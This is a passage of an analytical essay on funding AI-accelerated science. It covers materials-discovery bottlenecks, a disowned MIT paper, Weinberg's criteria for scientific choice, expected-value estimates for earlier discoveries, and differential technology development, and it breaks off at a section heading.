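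If design and laboratory work take four of the 15 years that a new alloy needs, doing them ten times faster saves only 3.6 years by the bottleneck formula. AI could save more if it also picked alloys that rarely fail in the later steps, since a failure in year ten wastes a decade. That requires predicting how a material will corrode, crack and age, which is much harder than predicting whether its crystal is stable.

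### The paper MIT disowned

For several months, one paper seemed to show that faster discovery leads to more products. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. He claimed to have data on 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had given its research teams, in random order, an AI tool for designing materials. The tool supposedly increased materials discovery by 44%, patent filings by 39% and product innovation by 17%.

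In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked for the paper to be removed from the preprint server where Toner-Rodgers had posted it. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its detailed findings. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists who had praised the paper, said they had also lost confidence in it.

This doesn't show that AI fails to speed up materials research. But the paper had seemed to measure the whole path from discovery to product, which is what funders most need to know about. Funders who relied on it now have to go back to studies of single steps.

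People still cite the 44% figure. In January 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) cited a research-intelligence firm for the claim that AI-assisted researchers make 44% more material discoveries. The figure probably comes from Toner-Rodgers's paper, since it closely matches his headline result. The review of self-driving laboratories and another review, *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, also still repeat the A-Lab's first claim of 41 new compounds.

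Anyone choosing between fields on evidence of speedups should therefore trace each figure to its data and find out who else can check that data. Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold counted structures in a public archive, so a sceptic can repeat the count. Toner-Rodgers did not name the company in his paper, which left outsiders unable to check his figures. Companies hold some of the best evidence, and a funder could ask an independent auditor to examine it in confidence before using it to decide where to move money.

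Even if the 44% figure had been genuine, it would have referred only to materials discovered, and the GNoME dispute shows that the number discovered can be far from the number that are useful.

### Laboratories and money in 2026

Ekin Doğuş Çubuk worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab. In 2025 he founded Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, to join prediction and synthesis in one system. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a profile for investors, describes the plan. An AI model reads the literature and simulates candidates, and robots mix and heat powders to make the best ones. The measured results then train the model, much as human ratings helped train ChatGPT. Failed experiments also go into the training data, which should help make up for the shortage of published failures.

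The company's first goal is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than current ones (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and the founders cite about 135 kelvin, or −138°C, as the highest temperature at which one has worked at normal pressure. They say it is an open question whether a model trained on superconductors will be much use for magnets, let alone for more distant problems. Investors put in $300 million at the start, and by March 2026 the company reportedly had customers in the semiconductor industry. Contrary Research notes that a higher valuation of $7 billion, then under discussion, rested on this early business and not on any demonstrated scientific breakthrough.

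In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Neon, which reads X-ray diffraction patterns. This is a sensible choice, since much of the A-Lab dispute was about how to read such patterns. *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the company's claim that Neon outperforms GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark, but Periodic built the benchmark. A blind test on the disputed A-Lab patterns, judged by crystallographers, would be more convincing.

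Other companies' reports of speed are also hard to interpret. Radical AI, whose chief science officer, Gerbrand Ceder, was a senior member of the A-Lab team, can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day, according to Rock-Torcivia. That figure doesn't show how many of the alloys are better than existing ones. Verdict's *CuspAI launches AI Materials Foundry, raises $450m Series B* reports the British company's claim that a project with the chemicals firm Kemira screened 300 trillion possible molecules and delivered 20 validated candidates in six months. That result is hard to judge without knowing what "validated" means, since a candidate that has passed a laboratory test may still be years from a factory.

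CuspAI has also secured exclusive rights to train AI on the ICSD and on the Cambridge Structural Database, another major archive. Chemists used the ICSD to show that many of the supposedly new crystals were not new. If the rights are as broad as they sound, university groups could have trouble training their own models on these databases. A government might then speed up the field more by paying for open data than by funding another model.

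Public money is going into several steps of materials research. The A-Lab belongs partly to Lawrence Berkeley, a national laboratory. The US Department of Energy is funding research that combines AI with X-ray measurements to understand how certain catalysts work, according to Caltech's *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026). Evertiq's *SandboxAQ wins $500M award to accelerate AI-led materials discovery* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce has awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, a company that designs materials with AI, for catalysts, batteries, magnets and replacements for harmful chemicals.

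Better general-purpose models may not make all this laboratory work unnecessary soon. The start-up Discovered Materials gave AI agents five open problems in materials science, with internet access and several days for each problem. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that the agents made little headway. A co-founder told him that problems in this field are harder to state precisely than those in mathematics. Fernholz adds that a newer model or much more computing power could change the result, and after what happened in mathematics between 2025 and 2026, it would be rash to rule that out.

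### When prediction outruns testing

The backlog of untested predictions is well documented, at least for inorganic crystals. The review *From prediction to realization* contrasts the millions of structures that AI had identified as stable with the several hundred that researchers had made. At its pace of 57 targets in 17 days, the A-Lab would need about 310 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals.

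The size of the backlog exaggerates the problem, because nobody needs to try every candidate material. The difficulty is knowing which ones to try. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) reports that the company's own benchmark produced more than 500 candidates that passed computer screening, but only one had a recipe that a grader considered plausible enough to attempt in a laboratory.

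Mistakes in the calculations also go uncorrected when nobody tests the predictions. Three of the A-Lab's failures pointed to probable errors in the stability calculations, including a poor setting for ytterbium in the database that supplied the targets. Without the experiments, those errors could have misled everyone else who used the calculations. This is a reason to test some predictions even when they are unlikely to yield a useful material.

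There is less evidence that funding goes to prediction at the expense of testing. Periodic Labs and Radical AI have raised large sums to build laboratories, which suggests that investors have noticed the shortage of experiments. SandboxAQ and CuspAI focus on software, but both plan to work with partners on the physical steps. Investors could still be passing over scale-up and qualification, where the work is slow and a company may struggle to keep the benefits to itself. That is conjecture, and checking it would require a breakdown of spending by step, which funding announcements rarely include.

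The idea that safety testing will fall behind AI-driven design is also conjecture, though testing has lagged behind new chemicals designed without AI. PFAS are industrial chemicals that persist in the environment for a very long time, and some of them harm human health. In 2009, DuPont introduced a group of PFAS known as GenX to replace an older one. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not publish its final assessment of GenX's toxicity until 2021.

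SandboxAQ's award covers new alternatives to PFAS. If AI gives industry fifty plausible replacements instead of five, and toxicologists can still test only five a year, companies will have to either wait or use some replacements before anyone understands the risks. AI could also help by predicting which candidates are toxic before anyone makes them, if regulators can judge such predictions. A funder can reduce the risk now by requiring each design grant to pay for toxicity tests on any chemical its recipients propose for production.

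## What an earlier discovery is worth

The sciences that AI can speed up most are not always the ones where earlier results would do the most good. Governments had to compare the value of different sciences long before AI. American federal spending on research and development rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought society would eventually have to limit this spending, and his *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) proposed questions for deciding which fields should get the money.

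His internal criteria, which concern how well scientists would do the work, are whether the field is ready for rapid progress and whether its people are competent. Only experts who know the field closely can judge this.

Weinberg's external criteria concern why anyone should fund a field. A field has technological merit if it helps reach a practical goal that society has already judged worthwhile, scientific merit if it helps neighbouring sciences, and social merit if it serves human welfare and values, for example by reducing sickness. Weinberg gave these criteria more weight than his internal ones because he thought society was no more obliged to support scientists than musicians.

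Weinberg also held that specialists cannot judge their own field's external merit. They usually made up the panels that advised the government, and they tend to think their own subject matters most, as an oceanographer does with oceanography. On such a panel, he wrote, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant" are usually the same people. Specialists also share unstated assumptions, so a referee checks whether a paper follows the field's rules but rarely asks whether the rules are any good. Weinberg wanted every panel to include researchers from neighbouring fields. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi went further and opposed all central direction of science.

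Bromley, a later presidential science adviser, had the same trouble with specialists. In *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?* (2003), he recalls that he enjoyed reading surveys of physics when he was a physicist but found them less helpful in the White House, because enthusiasts had written them and everything in them sounded as if it deserved more funding.

Weinberg applied his criteria to five fields, and the online reading notes *Criteria for scientific choice I, II* reproduce his verdicts. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit and thought nuclear energy deserved strong support. He believed the behavioural sciences mattered to every part of life, but doubted that their researchers knew how to approach the big problems. He thought high-energy physics, which studies the smallest particles, had excellent people but little bearing on other sciences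 or on human welfare. He considered crewed space exploration equally remote.

Weinberg was right about molecular biology but much too hopeful about nuclear energy. He expected that ten or fifteen years of modest spending could produce reactors able to power the world for millions of years. Such reactors still supply very little of the world's electricity. His laboratory designed reactors, so by his own argument nuclear energy was the field he was least fit to judge.

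### From a list of merits to a number

Bromley suggests scoring each field from 1 to 10 on six questions and adding up the scores, with extra weight for some questions if the judges agree on it beforehand. The questions cover new understanding, benefits to other sciences, improvements in the quality of life and similar matters. None directly addresses how likely the work is to succeed or whether someone else would do it anyway. Because the scores are added, a high score on one question can make up for a very low one on another.

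Multiplying avoids this, because a factor close to zero brings the whole result close to zero:

value of an earlier discovery = yearly benefit × years gained × chance of success × counterfactual share

The yearly benefit covers much of what Weinberg meant by technological and social merit. His internal criteria help estimate the chance of success. The counterfactual share is the part of the gain due to the funder.

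The years gained should be measured by how much sooner people start to benefit, which may be long after the discovery. If a vaccine is ready a year sooner but the factory needed to make it still opens on the same date, nobody gains anything. Slow take-up matters less. If a vaccine takes ten years to reach everyone but the roll-out starts a year sooner, each person gets it a year sooner, so the full year counts.

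It is easy to deduct AI's contribution twice. In the earlier catalyst example, AI and a government programme together brought the discovery forward by seven years, of which the programme contributed one. The government can enter seven years with a counterfactual share of one-seventh, or one year with a share of 100%. If it enters one year with a share of one-seventh, it gives itself too little credit.

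### Six months on Trefethen's list

Jacob Trefethen's list of medical technologies suits this calculation. In Hear This Idea's interview *Jacob Trefethen on Global Health R&D*, he says that he and about six colleagues at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) give away roughly $100 million a year for biomedical science. His list includes malaria vaccines and tuberculosis vaccines for adults. IFP reports that the technologies would together save around 3.6 million lives a year, and that all of them are achievable but will probably not be available within five years.

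If AI brought everything on the list forward by six months, the gain would be at most 1.8 million lives. If, for illustration, the effort has a 30% chance of success and half the gain would not have happened without it, the expected gain is at most 1.8 million × 0.3 × 0.5, or 270,000 lives. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the chance of success and the hypothetical share, neither of which is known well.

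| Chance of success | Counterfactual share | Expected lives saved by a six-month gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 270,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 90,000 |
| 30% | 10% | 54,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 18,000 |

If the programme cost $1 billion, saving a life would cost about $3,700 in the first row and $56,000 in the last. Reasonable people could hold either view, so a funder should calculate the whole range before committing the money.

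The 1.8 million is a ceiling. To save that many lives, every technology on the list would have to arrive six months sooner and reach everyone who needs it. Some lives may also be counted twice, if two technologies could each save the same person. And a better malaria vaccine should get credit only for the deaths that existing vaccines would not prevent. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, but two vaccines recommended by the World Health Organization are now reaching children across Africa, according to Works in Progress' *Inventing the second malaria vaccine*. If these two came to prevent 200,000 deaths a year, for example, even a perfect successor could prevent only the other 400,000.

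Programmes with the same expected gain of 270,000 lives can also carry very different risks. If every item on the list depends on one AI tool, the programme will most likely save nobody. If the items succeed or fail independently, the result will probably be closer to that figure. A foundation with many programmes can ignore the difference more easily than a minister who has committed a budget to one.

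### What markets leave undone

The counterfactual share tends to be highest where companies have little reason to do the work. IFP's examples are treatments that nobody can patent, replications of scientific studies, and basic research with no immediate commercial use.

An old drug might work against a second disease. Showing this could take an expensive trial, but once the patent has expired any manufacturer can sell the same pill, so the company that paid for the trial may never get its money back. When researchers repeat a study and find that its result was false, they save time for everyone who would have built on it, but those people are scattered across many laboratories and none of them pays for the replication. The benefits of basic research spread even more widely and may take decades to appear.

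A funder may therefore do more good in a field with a smaller total benefit. Suppose a new obesity drug would give people a million extra years of healthy life annually, and a new use for an unpatented drug would give them 200,000. The funder has a 50% chance of bringing either forward by a year. If companies are already competing to make the obesity drug, the counterfactual share might be 5%, and the expected gain is 25,000 healthy years. If hardly anyone is working on the unpatented drug, the share might be 60%, and the expected gain is 60,000.

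Research spending offers a rough clue to the counterfactual share. *A Quantitative Approach to Vaccine Funding* (Dib and Trefethen, 2025) compares each disease's expected burden with its research funding. It measures burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For malaria, it forecasts 33.5 million DALYs in 2050 and puts recent research funding at about $703 million a year, or $21 per DALY. An extra million dollars would probably make more difference for a disease with the same burden but only $2 of research funding per DALY.

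The ratio can mislead, partly because the funding database covers only some of the spending. A disease may also receive little money because scientists have no good ideas for treating it, in which case the counterfactual share is high but the chance of success is low. A funder who looks only for neglected fields will therefore choose some where success is unlikely.

### A trillion dollars from a little progress

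Economists also try to value scientific and technological progress as a whole. *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (Clancy, 2026) estimates what the United States would gain if income per person grew by 2.1% instead of the usual 2% for one year, after which growth returned to its usual rate.

The extra 0.1% is worth about $90 per person. Clancy assumes that people keep this gain every year because later technology builds on earlier technology. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years, so the total for 340 million people is $765 billion.

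He then adds the value of better health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years a year for decades. If progress were 5% faster for one year, the same proportional increase as from 2% to 2.1%, life expectancy would rise by another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days per person. US health officials value a year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million. At the lowest figure, the extra days are worth $479 billion, which brings the total to about $1.2 trillion.

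This calculation assumes that technology causes the growth in income and most of the gains in life expectancy, and that the benefits reach nearly everyone. If technology caused only half of the gains in life expectancy, the health benefit would fall by about $240 billion. The calculation also ignores future generations and gives distant benefits the same weight as immediate ones. Clancy built a fuller model that deals with both, and it also gives $1.2 trillion at his default settings. He works for a fund at Coefficient Giving that aims to speed up progress. His figure covers only benefits, though he has separately modelled science that also brings biological dangers.

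The $1.2 trillion is the value of the progress. To calculate the return on research spending, a funder also has to know how much progress the money buys. If an extra $100 billion of research produced the whole 0.1-point rise in growth, society would get back about $12 for each dollar. If it produced only a tenth of the rise, society would get back about $1.20. These returns are illustrations, and better estimates would be valuable. Clancy's post advertises grants for studies of the return on public research, part of a project his fund runs with the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

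People who favour broad acceleration can fairly cite the trillion-dollar figure, since it suggests that even an expensive and inefficient way of speeding up science in general could pay for itself. The figure is much less useful for choosing between chemistry and neuroscience, because Clancy credits the growth to technology as a whole.

### Research with no known use

The product works badly for research that has no foreseeable use, because nobody can estimate the yearly benefit. Suppose a particle physics experiment has a tiny chance of leading to a technology worth £1 trillion. The experiment is worth £100 million if that chance is one in 10,000, but only £1 million if it is one in a million. No physicist can tell which of these odds is right, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess.

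Weinberg's low grade for high-energy physics led to an exchange on this problem with Victor Weisskopf, then director of the European particle physics laboratory CERN. In *Two Open Letters* (1964), they accepted the same criteria but reached opposite verdicts. Weisskopf argued that protons and neutrons make up all ordinary matter, so research into their structure cannot be remote from other sciences. He wrote that relativity also had little bearing on most research, but its insight into space and time would have justified even more money than high-energy physics was getting.

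Weinberg replied that relativity had been cheap, and that he did not object to cheap discoveries. He compared high-energy physics with quantum mechanics. In 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up chemistry and most of physics, but few sciences in 1964 needed new findings about subnuclear particles in order to advance.

Weisskopf counted a discovery as relevant if it changed how people understand nature, while Weinberg counted it as relevant if it let other scientists get on with their work. Weinberg's version is easier to use in a calculation, because a funder can ask chemists and biologists which missing result delays them most and count the time they would save as a benefit. But this leaves out understanding for its own sake, which is the main reason many people want to know what matter is made of.

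The calculation would also have left out the World Wide Web, CERN's best-known product, because nobody in 1963 could have foreseen it. Weinberg thought the bearing of high-energy physics on technology was "essentially nil", but in 1989 Tim Berners-Lee proposed the Web at CERN as a way for physicists to share information. The Web didn't depend on any discovery about particles, and someone else would probably have built something similar within a few years, so CERN may have made only a modest difference.

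In his 1964 sequel, Weinberg suggested that governments fund basic science as a fixed percentage of what they spend on the applied fields that may use it, so that biology's budget would rise and fall with those of medicine and agriculture. This avoids guessing the value of each project, though someone still has to choose the percentage. It also gives little help to cosmology, which has no obvious applied field. Weinberg compared the purest science to art, and this comparison may be the more honest basis for funding it. A government can decide how much it wants to spend on understanding the universe and keep that money separate from the budget for programmes intended to produce cures.

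### Whether anyone can judge promise in advance

Someone still has to choose between projects within a basic research budget. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that demanding a guarantee before starting got the order wrong, since only the research could supply one. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, answers that scientists can have good reasons to pursue an idea before they have good reasons to believe it. When Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, his theory was less developed than the ancient one he wanted to replace. Fischer cites Lichtenstein's argument that Copernicus was betting on how the two theories would improve, and thought more repairs were unlikely to make the old one both simpler and more accurate.

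Fischer points out that most philosophers have studied the promise of theories and neglected the promise of experiments. An experiment is more promising if it has a simple design and will give a clear signal. Funders can check both beforehand, as they could have for the Liverpool robot that measured hydrogen. They can learn more from these qualities about whether an experiment will work than about how much will follow from it, since a clear answer may still be dull.

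A field's track record helps too, but people tend to judge old decisions by what they know now. Weinberg admitted that he saw the urgency of quantum mechanics only in retrospect. Fischer also doubts that a general theory of promise can settle particular funding decisions. Funders still need to judge whether one project's results are worth more than another's and how to weigh basic knowledge against the money spent on it, and Fischer considers both comparisons difficult.

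Fruitfulness therefore looks partly predictable. Funders could learn how predictable it is by asking reviewers to record their forecasts and checking them ten years later. They would also need to fund some low-scoring projects at random, because otherwise they would not find out which good projects reviewers had scored too low.

AI may change what reviewers consider promising without their noticing. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, quote the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who argued that testing hypotheses costs so much that economy should override every other consideration in choosing between them. AI makes some projects much cheaper, so by Peirce's reasoning scientists should do more of them. But Ting and colleagues worry that if scientists never state their reasons for choosing a topic, they will drift towards whatever AI makes easy. A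 funder can guard against this by estimating a discovery's yearly benefit before asking what AI can do.

### Different people, different benefits

Even if we could forecast the results perfectly, they would still be hard to compare. Weinberg called the fields on his list "incommensurable", meaning they share no common measure, but said governments would have to choose between them anyway. He thought nearly everyone would value more food and less sickness. He found national prestige harder to judge, and asked whether a man on the Moon would bring more of it than a polio vaccine.

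Clancy puts health and income on one scale by assigning a dollar value to a year of life. Using the top of the official range, $1.5 million, instead of the bottom would have raised his total from $1.2 trillion to about $3.3 trillion. Economists sometimes infer such values from the extra wages that people demand for dangerous work. If every country used its own wages, a year of life would be valued less in a poor country than in a rich one, and a tuberculosis vaccine could rank below a drug for wealthier patients with a much smaller burden of disease.

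DALYs avoid this by counting a year of healthy life the same regardless of where the person lives. However, they leave out income and knowledge, so they can rank two vaccines but cannot compare a vaccine with a better battery.

Funders can sometimes choose between programmes without measuring every benefit in the same unit. Suppose one programme would save 10,000 years of healthy life and another, at the same cost, would raise people's incomes by £1 billion. The first is better if a year of healthy life is worth more than £100,000. A minister who publishes that figure lets everyone see what the choice depends on. It also matters who gets the £1 billion, since an extra £1,000 means far more to a family living on £2,000 a year than to one living on £200,000. Scientists can estimate the years of life saved and economists the gain in income, but neither group has special authority on how to weigh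 one against the other.

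## Why the order of discoveries matters

The calculation in the previous section values each discovery on its own, so a vaccine that arrives a year sooner is worth the same whatever else scientists discover that year. This doesn't work when one discovery creates a danger and another removes it, because the harm then depends on which comes first. *Differential Technology Development*, by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, gives a historical example. European ships reached the Americas about three centuries before anyone had a smallpox vaccine, and the diseases they carried caused enormous epidemics. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, many of the people who died in those epidemics might have survived.

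### Bostrom's principle

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the policy of changing this order "differential technological development". He defined it as trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

Bostrom started from the weakness of bans. A ban that some people break may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a little cheating does only a little harm, but a single release of a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild could be fatal. He thought governments had more influence over when technologies arrive than over whether they do. He therefore wanted defences against such machines to be ready before many states could build them, and vaccines, drugs and sensors to come before biological weapons. He considered an advance neutral for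 security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless it came from a country "we identify as responsible".

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) broadened the principle. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, the broader version favours technologies that reduce existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential), whether these come from nature or from other technologies. It would therefore also favour a system for deflecting asteroids.

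The book also answers the objection that steering technology is futile because someone will eventually develop everything useful that is feasible. Bostrom calls this prediction the technological completion conjecture. *Differential technological development*, an online introduction, quotes his reply that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He adds that scientists rarely oppose a funding increase on the grounds that someone else will do the work anyway.

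### Four kinds of technology

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into advice for funders and regulators. Their model was clean energy, which governments promoted to limit the harm from fossil fuels. Instead of judging each technology separately, a funder looks at how the technologies in a portfolio affect one another and changes their timing to reduce a particular risk. Sandbrink and colleagues divide the portfolio into four categories:

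- Risk-increasing technologies do harm gradually or could cause a catastrophe, as nuclear weapons could.
- Safety technologies change a risk-increasing technology to make it less harmful. For example, since the 1960s engineers have fitted nuclear weapons with locks that reduce the risk of misuse.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without changing its source. A vaccine protects people from an engineered virus but leaves the virus as it was.
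- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant.

The boundaries between these categories are blurred. Sandberg, who worked on the paper, classes crumple zones as defensive, even though they change the car itself. For a funder, the more useful distinction is whose cooperation a technology needs. A lock on a weapon requires the consent of the weapon's owner, while a vaccine can protect people without it.

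The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the approach but kept its two requirements. People must be able to identify a technology's effects and change the timing of its arrival. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible. The 2022 version describes the approach as one way to find options, which governments should then weigh against wider concerns.

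According to Sandberg's chapter, the approach works best when the defence is simple, spreads easily and acts directly on the problem. It also helps if few people have worked on the defence before, or if researchers can improve a technical core that already exists. The approach works badly for general-purpose technologies, because they have too many effects to predict.

Encryption meets these conditions unusually well. Cryptographers have known for years that a large quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, and they know what a replacement has to do. The US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to put one in place. Even in this case, they have less time than it seems, because a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them once the computer exists.

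### Calculating the period of exposure

A simple illustration shows why timing matters. Suppose a new technology creates a 1% chance of disaster each year until a defence removes the danger completely. If the defence arrives four years after the danger, the chance of getting through all four years safely is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96.1%. The total risk is therefore about 3.9%. In general:

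total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the yearly chance of disaster and n is the period of exposure in years.

| What arrives a year sooner | Period of exposure | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 3.9% |
| Only the defence | 3 years | 3.0% |
| Only the danger | 5 years | 4.9% |
| Both | 4 years | 3.9% |

The last row matters to anyone who funds whole fields. If extra money brings everything in a field forward by a year, the danger arrives sooner along with the defence. The field may still be worth speeding up for its other benefits, but the funder can't count greater safety among them.

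Speeding up all the research has a different effect from a one-year head start. Suppose the danger is ten years away and the defence fourteen. If research on both goes twice as fast, they arrive after five and seven years, which halves the period of exposure and cuts the total risk to 2.0%. Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2002 to argue for developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, before advanced nanotechnology. He thought superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology so much that the defences would arrive soon after the dangerous machines. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen objects that this is "not obvious at all", because superintelligence could help attackers more than defenders.

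AI could also lengthen the period of exposure while speeding up both the danger and the defence. Suppose the danger needs ten years of computer work, while the defence needs seven years of computer work followed by seven years of trials and manufacturing. If AI doubles the speed of the computer work alone, the danger arrives after five years and the defence after ten and a half. The exposure grows from four years to five and a half, and the total risk rises to 5.4%. In that case, funding faster trials would probably improve safety more than funding better AI.

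All these figures are for a perfect defence. If the defence only halves the yearly chance of disaster, getting it a year sooner reduces the total risk by about half a percentage point instead of one.

### When a few months could matter

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* claims that even a small speed-up could be crucial if it makes a protective capability arrive before a dangerous one instead of after it. IFP likewise argues that well-chosen interventions could "flip the ordering" of attack and defence, because AI advances fastest where it has plenty of data and few real-world obstacles, and a funder can add data and remove obstacles. Suppose AI will be able to find serious flaws in banking software by March and repair them by June. A funder who gets the repair tool ready four months sooner, by February, would eliminate the period when AI can find the flaws but not repair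 them.

In the simple model, though, reversing the order has no special value. With a 1% yearly risk, removing three months of exposure lowers the total risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, whether the exposure falls from three months to nothing or from 48 months to 45.

Reversing the order of discoveries becomes important when most of the danger comes at the start. For example, criminals who learn of a software flaw may rush to use it before anyone repairs it. If the chance of disaster is 5% in the first month and almost zero afterwards, a defence that arrives two months late is nearly useless, while one that arrives a day early prevents most of the harm. Forethought's claim is therefore most convincing for dangers that strike quickly and for capabilities that would otherwise arrive close together. Rapid AI progress makes both more likely, but also makes it harder to predict which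 capability will come first.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, brought similar ideas to a wider audience. Fortune (2023) describes his 10,000-word essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his position d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, differential, decentralised and democratic. Many people know it as defensive accelerationism.

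In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Within a day, pocket air testers can detect the new virus, and many buildings already filter their air. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary medical equipment are due within weeks. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months without a mandatory lockdown. Buterin wants similar defences against physical attacks, hacking and deception.

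Buterin insists on decentralised power, whereas Bostrom in 2002 recommended developing surveillance vigorously because it could help enforce rules. Buterin worries that the authorities may themselves be dangerous, or may simply be wrong, as he thinks the World Health Organization was when it took years to accept that Covid spreads through the air. He also links defence to political freedom, because where attack is easy, people look for a strong protector, who may then stay in power for good.

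Some protections are hard to decentralise. The locks on nuclear weapons, for example, work only if a central authority controls the codes. Buterin's condition is easier to meet with air filters and secure software, which people can install themselves.

Buterin also points out that many defences are useful in peacetime. Solar panels and batteries can provide clean energy for a growing economy and supply power after an attack on the grid. Funders can back such technology with more confidence, because it will be worth having even if the danger never appears.

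### Four premises

Bostrom, Sandbrink and Buterin differ on politics and emphasis, but the case for changing the order of discoveries depends on the same four premises:

1. People can foresee roughly which dangers and defences are coming, and in what order.
2. They can tell a defence from a danger.
3. A single funder or government can change the order.
4. Others will not undo the change.

If each of the four premises independently had a 70% chance of being true for a given technology, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. A funder can improve these odds by choosing technologies carefully, since each premise is much more likely to hold for some than for others.

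#### Foreseeing the order

Inventors and governments have often misjudged what a technology would do. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation to help design a stealth bomber. IFP notes that in 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann correctly predicted the automation that semiconductors would bring and the threat of climate change, but wrongly expected cheap nuclear energy.

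Sandberg replies that some dangers are easier to anticipate. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than an ordinary one because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Dangers are also easier to foresee when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Car makers had decades to learn from crashes before nearly everyone owned a car.

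The funder needs good reason to think that the danger will come before the defence and that the defence will work against it, but doesn't need exact dates. In the illustration, getting the defence a year sooner saves about one percentage point whether the danger would have come four years before it or six.

Another option is to wait for signs of danger. IFP suggests testing new AI systems for worrying abilities while few people have access to them. This could give governments an "adaptation buffer", or time to prepare before the abilities spread. Six months would be long enough to repair a lot of software or distribute stored masks, but probably too short to build a factory.

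#### Telling defence from offence

Nielsen has found that well-informed people confidently disagree about whether the same technology would make the world safer or more dangerous. A shield against nuclear missiles could protect a country, but it may also make that country more willing to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation. Some people think connecting brains to computers would help humans keep up with AI, while others fear that companies or governments could use the connection to control people. Technology for cooling the planet could limit the harm from climate change or disrupt the Indian monsoon.

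Even Bostrom's examples now seem dated. Nielsen suspects that few people today would describe building superintelligence as a way to reduce risk. He wonders whether the technologies people call defensive depend on what the public fears at the time, since in 2002 nanotechnology was a more prominent fear than superintelligence. If so, a list of defensive technologies made today could seem just as dated in twenty years.

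Some technologies reduce risk much more clearly. Nielsen accepts flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety as examples. Sandberg observes that people often disagree about whether a technology is good but less often about what would make it safer. It may help to ask how much a defence depends on other people's reactions. An air filter removes viruses however a hostile government reacts, while a missile shield makes a country safer only if its rivals respond calmly.

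The forum post *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence. If engineers could build them, it would be much easier to classify technologies as defensive or offensive. For now, Nielsen recommends that people with different views regularly reassess each project, since new uses can make a defensive technology offensive, or the reverse.

#### Changing the order alone

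One willing funder can be enough to get a defence started. Sandberg explains this with the unilateralist's curse, which applies when any one of several groups can take an action that affects everybody. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release a dangerous organism, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. Having many independent funders likewise makes a good project more likely to go ahead. If ten funders each have a 30% chance of recognising a useful vaccine project, the chance that at least one pays for it is 97%. Both figures assume that the groups decide independently. Funders who read the same reports and consult the same experts are more likely to miss the same project.

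Starting a project is easier than changing the order of discoveries. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme each sped up their technology by at least a decade, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power took longer. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by about 89%. No single buyer was responsible for all of those doublings, although early buyers made panels cheaper for later ones.

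A smaller programme can still change who controls a technology. IFP credits the Human Genome Project with putting gene sequences in the public domain, which helped prevent companies from taking out broad patents on them.

Even after a defence is invented, people remain exposed until it is properly used. The US government required locks on its nuclear weapons, but the armed forces resented them and put off using them properly for years. According to one account that Sandberg cites, the codes may have been set to all zeros. Funders who want a safer order of discoveries therefore need to plan for adoption as well as research.

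#### What others do in response

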